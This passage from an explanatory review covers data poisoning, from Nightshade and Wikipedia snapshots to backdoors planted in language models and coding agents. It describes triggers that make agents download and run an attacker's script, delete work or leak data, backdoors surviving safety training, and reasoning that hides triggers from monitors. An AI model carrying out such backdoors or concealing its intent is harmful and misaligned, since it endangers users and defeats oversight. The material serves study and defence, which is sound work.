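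For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, they estimated that this would protect about 90% of articles from a randomly timed attack. A more thorough defence would be to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Volunteers make about half of all reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth. Neither method catches an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader, and both work less well on articles that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues reported no change to the snapshots.

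They also proposed a public record of every address, caption and hash in a dataset. Developers could use it to check that the maintainer had given them all the same list, and to trace and remove a bad source more easily later. But a record of where a picture came from doesn't show whether its owner was honest. General web crawls are even harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to compare them with and pages often change for ordinary reasons. A developer could accept a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites, which would force the attacker to poison more sites but would also exclude most unusual material.

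Reviewers of the 2023 paper objected that its attacks work only on datasets without standard integrity checks. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those checks.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some people poison web data openly. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. The tool is meant to deter companies from ignoring an artist's request not to copy a picture, since a company that does so risks damaging its own model.

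Nightshade resembles the feature collision attack. To damage a generator's ability to draw dogs, it slightly alters real dog photos that have accurate captions, so that the generator's features for them resemble those of cat pictures. These cat pictures come from an image generator and are all very typical, so the poisoned photos push training in the same direction. Ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects partly cancel.

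Shan and colleagues updated the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with 100,000 new images. When 100 of these were poisoned, the generator drew the wrong thing for the targeted word 85% of the time. It also failed 76% of the time on closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", but hardly ever on unrelated ones. Poisoning 250 different words with 100 images each made the generator's pictures much worse in general. Filters based on training loss and filters based on the match between picture and caption each found fewer than half the poisoned images, even when set to reject 10% of the clean ones.

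The number of poisoned images needed depends on how many clean images in the training data are related to the targeted word. In tests on a generator trained from scratch, the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as related clean ones. LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images, has about 624,000 related to dragons. If the ratio held for a generator trained from scratch on the whole collection, poisoning "dragon" would take around 12,500 images, so artists would have to coordinate.

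Many artists have tried Nightshade, which was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hinders the copying of an artist's style. These figures indicate demand for such protection, but they don't measure whether Nightshade has harmed a commercial generator. Shan and colleagues tested it only on models that they had trained or updated themselves.

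Developers can also clean the pictures. Because the tools are public, anyone can make pairs of clean and poisoned images and train a network to recognise the added pattern and subtract it. *LightShed*, the work behind the Cambridge announcement, detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of the patterns. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose models can also defeat such protections. Shan and colleagues had argued that detection alone would help artists, because developers would leave the poisoned pictures out. That argument fails if developers can remove the poison and train on the pictures.

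### Campaigns against chatbots

In 2026, campaigners began trying to corrupt text as well. Poison Fountain, launched in January, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect damaging training data. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. By August, a Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a wider movement. Fortune (2025) reported research in which a small number of documents affected language models of every size tested, so the campaigners may not need much text. But none of these reports shows that a campaign has changed a trained model.

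The most striking successes probably involve retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and adds the pages it finds to its input. AdNews reported that misinformation groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Trump had died of rabies. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Training and releasing a model normally takes longer than that, so despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching.

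If a false answer comes from retrieval, the operator can fix it by blocking the page, because the model's weights haven't changed, but an answer learned in training can persist after the page is gone. Asking the same question with web search switched off would help to tell the two apart.

Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian propaganda websites with few human readers, publishes its articles mainly for chatbots to pick up. A chatbot that links to one of these articles has probably retrieved it while answering, so the link is not evidence that the network has poisoned the model's training data.

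### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have appropriate safeguards against it, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The article also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which it calls "model poisoning", though federated learning researchers use that term for manipulated updates. It doesn't prescribe hashes or any other specific method, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot or image generator merely because the model was trained on web data.

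As of December 2026, these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. The European Parliament (2026) said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards were ready first.

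## Poisoning language models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but often doesn't follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that people favour. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes.

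Different attackers can reach different stages of training. Anyone who can get text onto the web, for example by editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot, has some chance of poisoning the pretraining data. Developers collect most post-training data privately, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, such as a contractor who writes examples.

### A fixed number of documents

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison in pretraining data as a percentage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted several kinds of backdoor by controlling 0.1% of the data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally use more text for larger models. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters would need 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to poison 260 million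 of them to reach 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the 20-token rule, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, repeating every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

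The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. If each token in a passage had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

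The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. At the old rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

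Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. Documents without the trigger may also do little to undo what a model has learned about it, just as photos without stickers left the knife filter's backdoor in place. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern in CLIP, where the number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share of the training data.

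An attack can need more than 250 poisoned examples. In a second set of experiments, the team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But the attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same training batch, perhaps because the model needs several separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. When whole batches were poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 passages, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

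Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it in a base model. They can test a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests only after post-training, because a base model has not been trained to refuse them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training, and that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data. In 2024 experiments by Zhang and Rando's team, gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not.

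### Poisoned instructions and preferences

An insider with access to the fine-tuning data may need even fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. That is 5–9% of 1,000 examples, but less than 0.1% of 100,000. The size of the training steps made more difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the smallest step size and 20 at the largest.

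In an earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) also used about 100 examples to make a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make it judge every text about a certain politician or product unfavourably.

The poisoned answers don't have to contain anything harmful. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a trigger word to harmful questions and gave the single word "Sure" as the answer. After training on about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often went on to answer new harmful questions that contained the trigger, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to say "Sure" and stop. A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss these examples, and their questions resemble those in safety datasets, which contain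 many harmful questions paired with refusals.

Attackers can also poison preference data, which affects the language model less directly. Developers often use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and then train the language model to get high scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the choices so that the finished model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The poisoned choices must first change the reward model's scores, and those scores must then change the language model.

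In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could persist through standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

### From a web page to a command on the user's computer

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent that runs commands than in a chatbot that only writes text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone who can only put documents on the web could plant a backdoor in such an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into a command-line agent, which answers requests in ordinary language with commands for a computer to run. The post-training consisted of fine-tuning on more than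 140,000 examples, preference training and reinforcement learning.

The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a fixed command in the model can do different things to different victims.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the victim's own request can activate the backdoor, as with the semantic backdoors in federated models. The backdoor worked about as well on paths that were not in the poisoned data as on those that were.

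The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test requests per trigger. The table shows how often the agent produced the attacker's command after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary path, one try | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 | Rare string, one try | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
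| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the higher figures, arguing that an agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a user who makes a single request faces the one-try rate, which is about half for the largest model and an ordinary path.

The gap between the two rates also shows that some requests are much more vulnerable than others. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per try, 32 tries would produce the command at least once for 44% of requests (1 − 0.982^32), but the actual figure was 10.5%. For those requests, the agent produced the command in roughly one try out of six.

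Part of the ordinary path's advantage probably comes from how the triggers were tested. The researchers put the path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is plausible. They put the rare string in a note attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files last changed, and excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything, so an agent had to depart much further from the request to run the attacker's command. Models trained without poison never produced the command on either set of requests, so the backdoor was responsible for all the successes, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task.

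The form of the poison greatly affected the attack's success. One version used mock conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The other, which produced the results in the table, used ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With an ordinary path and a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of requests using the mock conversations, compared with 92.7% using the stated facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief, which is plausible but untested.

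The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Those with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% without poisoning. When the team removed the trigger from the test requests, at most 0.06% of responses contained the attacker's command.

### Do larger models need more poison?

Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found that success rose steeply with size. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text, so the poison's share of the training data fell as the models grew. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same rate of poison, so the number of poisoned documents also stayed fixed. The results are compatible if larger models learn more from each poisoned document and extra clean text cancels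 some of that advantage.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether a constant number of documents is enough for an agent backdoor. Their main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. When they used fewer documents with the largest model and the rare string, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries fell from 20% in the training run used for comparison to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The two lower figures come from one run each, so the difference between them is probably noise. The 1.4% with 2,500 documents is still worrying for a widely used agent, but this attack is far less reliable than the gibberish attack was with 250.

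The results also varied widely between training runs, with the 32-try success rate ranging from 24% to 84% for 1.7 billion parameters and an ordinary path. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one. The trend supports this, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger with much longer post-training.

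### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Many developers download a checkpoint, the file of a trained model's weights, and run it inside a coding agent. Whoever publishes the checkpoint has the same control as the dishonest supplier in the BadNets experiments. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Northeastern University backdoored two models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. When the agent read a trigger in a file or a tool's output, it issued a command that deleted the user's work, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote access.

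They fine-tuned the models on records of an agent solving about 2,400 coding tasks, plus poisoned records and a clean counterpart for each. Their reported poisoning rates of 25% and 50% are relative to the number of original clean records. Poisoned records made up 17% and 25% of all the training data.

On tasks like those in training, the backdoors worked at least 86% of the time at both rates. On five open-source projects that were not in the training data, they worked 33–63% of the time at the lower rate and 84–95% at the higher one. In a test with less poison, about 8% of the data or less, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects. These shares are much larger than the 0.1% in the pretraining attack, but they are hard to compare with it because they are measured against a few thousand long fine-tuning records rather than 100 billion pretraining tokens. An attacker who publishes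 a checkpoint also has little reason to limit the amount of poison, because nobody else sees the training data.

A user who read the agent's reasoning could have caught the backdoor. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned records included reasoning that openly mentioned the trigger and the attacker's command. When the researchers left that reasoning out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. Syros and colleagues point to other work in which backdoored models produced innocent-looking reasoning, so reading the reasoning may not remain a reliable way to catch a backdoor.

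Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary work, so the team followed it with a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. On a test of terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31% to 24% after the poisoning, then rose to 36% after the reinforcement learning. A user who compared the original and final models on this test would have preferred the backdoored one. On a test of real software bugs, the smaller model's score fell from 43% to 38%, then recovered to 41%.

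A checkpoint's publisher can't choose which agent software a victim will use. The team trained the backdoor with records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it worked more than 90% of the time on unfamiliar projects. It also worked 74–77% of the time in Pi, an open-source agent, and 37–63% of the time in OpenAI's Codex, where commands have a different format. The researchers also made a version that worked only when a particular Claude Code tool was available. This limits the attack to one group of users and would also hide the backdoor from anyone who tested the checkpoint in different software.

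In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. An attacker who poisons only the dataset is weaker, because they control the examples a developer downloads to fine-tune a clean model but not the training.

An attacker may not need to train a model to backdoor it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique is called Lazarus. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

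Attackers can also target agents that improve themselves. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) attacked three coding agents that modify themselves and use benchmark scores to judge the changes. The attacker supplied benchmark tasks that encouraged insecure code, aiming to make the modified agent write insecure code in unrelated work too. The tests were a proof of concept with five tasks for each type of security flaw.

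### Filtering the training data

The obvious defence is to filter out the poison before training. It is hard to say how well this would work, because neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested a filter. Both teams added their poison directly to already collected data.

A filter should easily detect the gibberish documents, which contain hundreds of random tokens. The technical texts in the agent attack look much more normal. A developer could search for commands that download and run scripts, but genuine installation guides contain many such commands.

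A filter also has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker gets 2,500 into a collection and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. The constant-count result makes partial filtering less useful than it would be if attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the collection, because a larger collection gives them more places to hide the same number of documents.

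### Training on clean data afterwards

Further clean training has removed some backdoors but barely weakened others. In the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues, more clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. It also made the backdoor harder to find by accident, because the model stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. When the team fine-tuned Llama with all the poison at the start, 100,000 subsequent clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

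The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor did. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the developer in this test knew what kind of misbehaviour to train against.

The agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues was much more durable. With an ordinary path and a 4-billion-parameter model, its 32-try success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. None of this post-training was designed to counter the backdoor, and little of it would have contradicted what the model had learned about the trigger. Testing the base model could also have given false reassurance. Before fine-tuning, the success rate averaged only 30%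 because the model had not yet learned the format in which it would receive requests.

The backdoors in Syros and colleagues' checkpoints also survived clean reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, the success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. This is a weaker test, since the training lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore the model's performance.

Methods designed to remove backdoors may do better. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

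### Scanning a model for triggers

A company that downloads a checkpoint can't filter the data the model was trained on, but it can examine the model. Ordinary malware scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model file, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code for them to find.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for such backdoors in a paper called *The Trigger in the Haystack*. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) explains that it requires no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, including poisoned examples:

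1. Let the model generate many texts without a prompt, in the hope that some contain fragments of the poison.
2. Look for strings of words that keep recurring.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and measure how it changes the model's output and its attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one.
4. Rank the strings by how closely these changes resemble the effects of known triggers.

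*Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, which varies from case to case. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

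These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but it works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. A trigger consisting of many different file paths might be similarly hard to recover, though nobody seems to have tried the scanner on Hu and colleagues' models.

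A scanner can sometimes work without finding the exact trigger, because some backdoored language models respond to substitutes, just as some image networks responded to patches smaller than the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore substitutes. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, and the clean counterparts in Syros and colleagues' training data taught their models to respond to the trigger alone.

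Another approach is to look for signs that a model is about to misbehave, whatever the trigger. This can be done with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in models backdoored for the purpose, probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99 without needing examples of the trigger. As with the detectors for image classifiers, this result may not hold against an attacker who designs the backdoor to avoid detection.

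Microsoft reports that agents based on frontier models can identify the unusual weights when a backdoor was made by editing a few neurons. This is a promising way to check a downloaded model, but training on poisoned data spreads changes over many weights and may not leave any that are so obviously unusual.

An operator can also restrict what the agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few privileges and asking a person to approve risky commands, since the attack does no harm until the computer runs the command. They did not measure how many attacks these precautions would stop. A rule against running downloaded scripts would block the one command they studied, but it would not stop a backdoored coding agent from inserting a security flaw into the code it writes.
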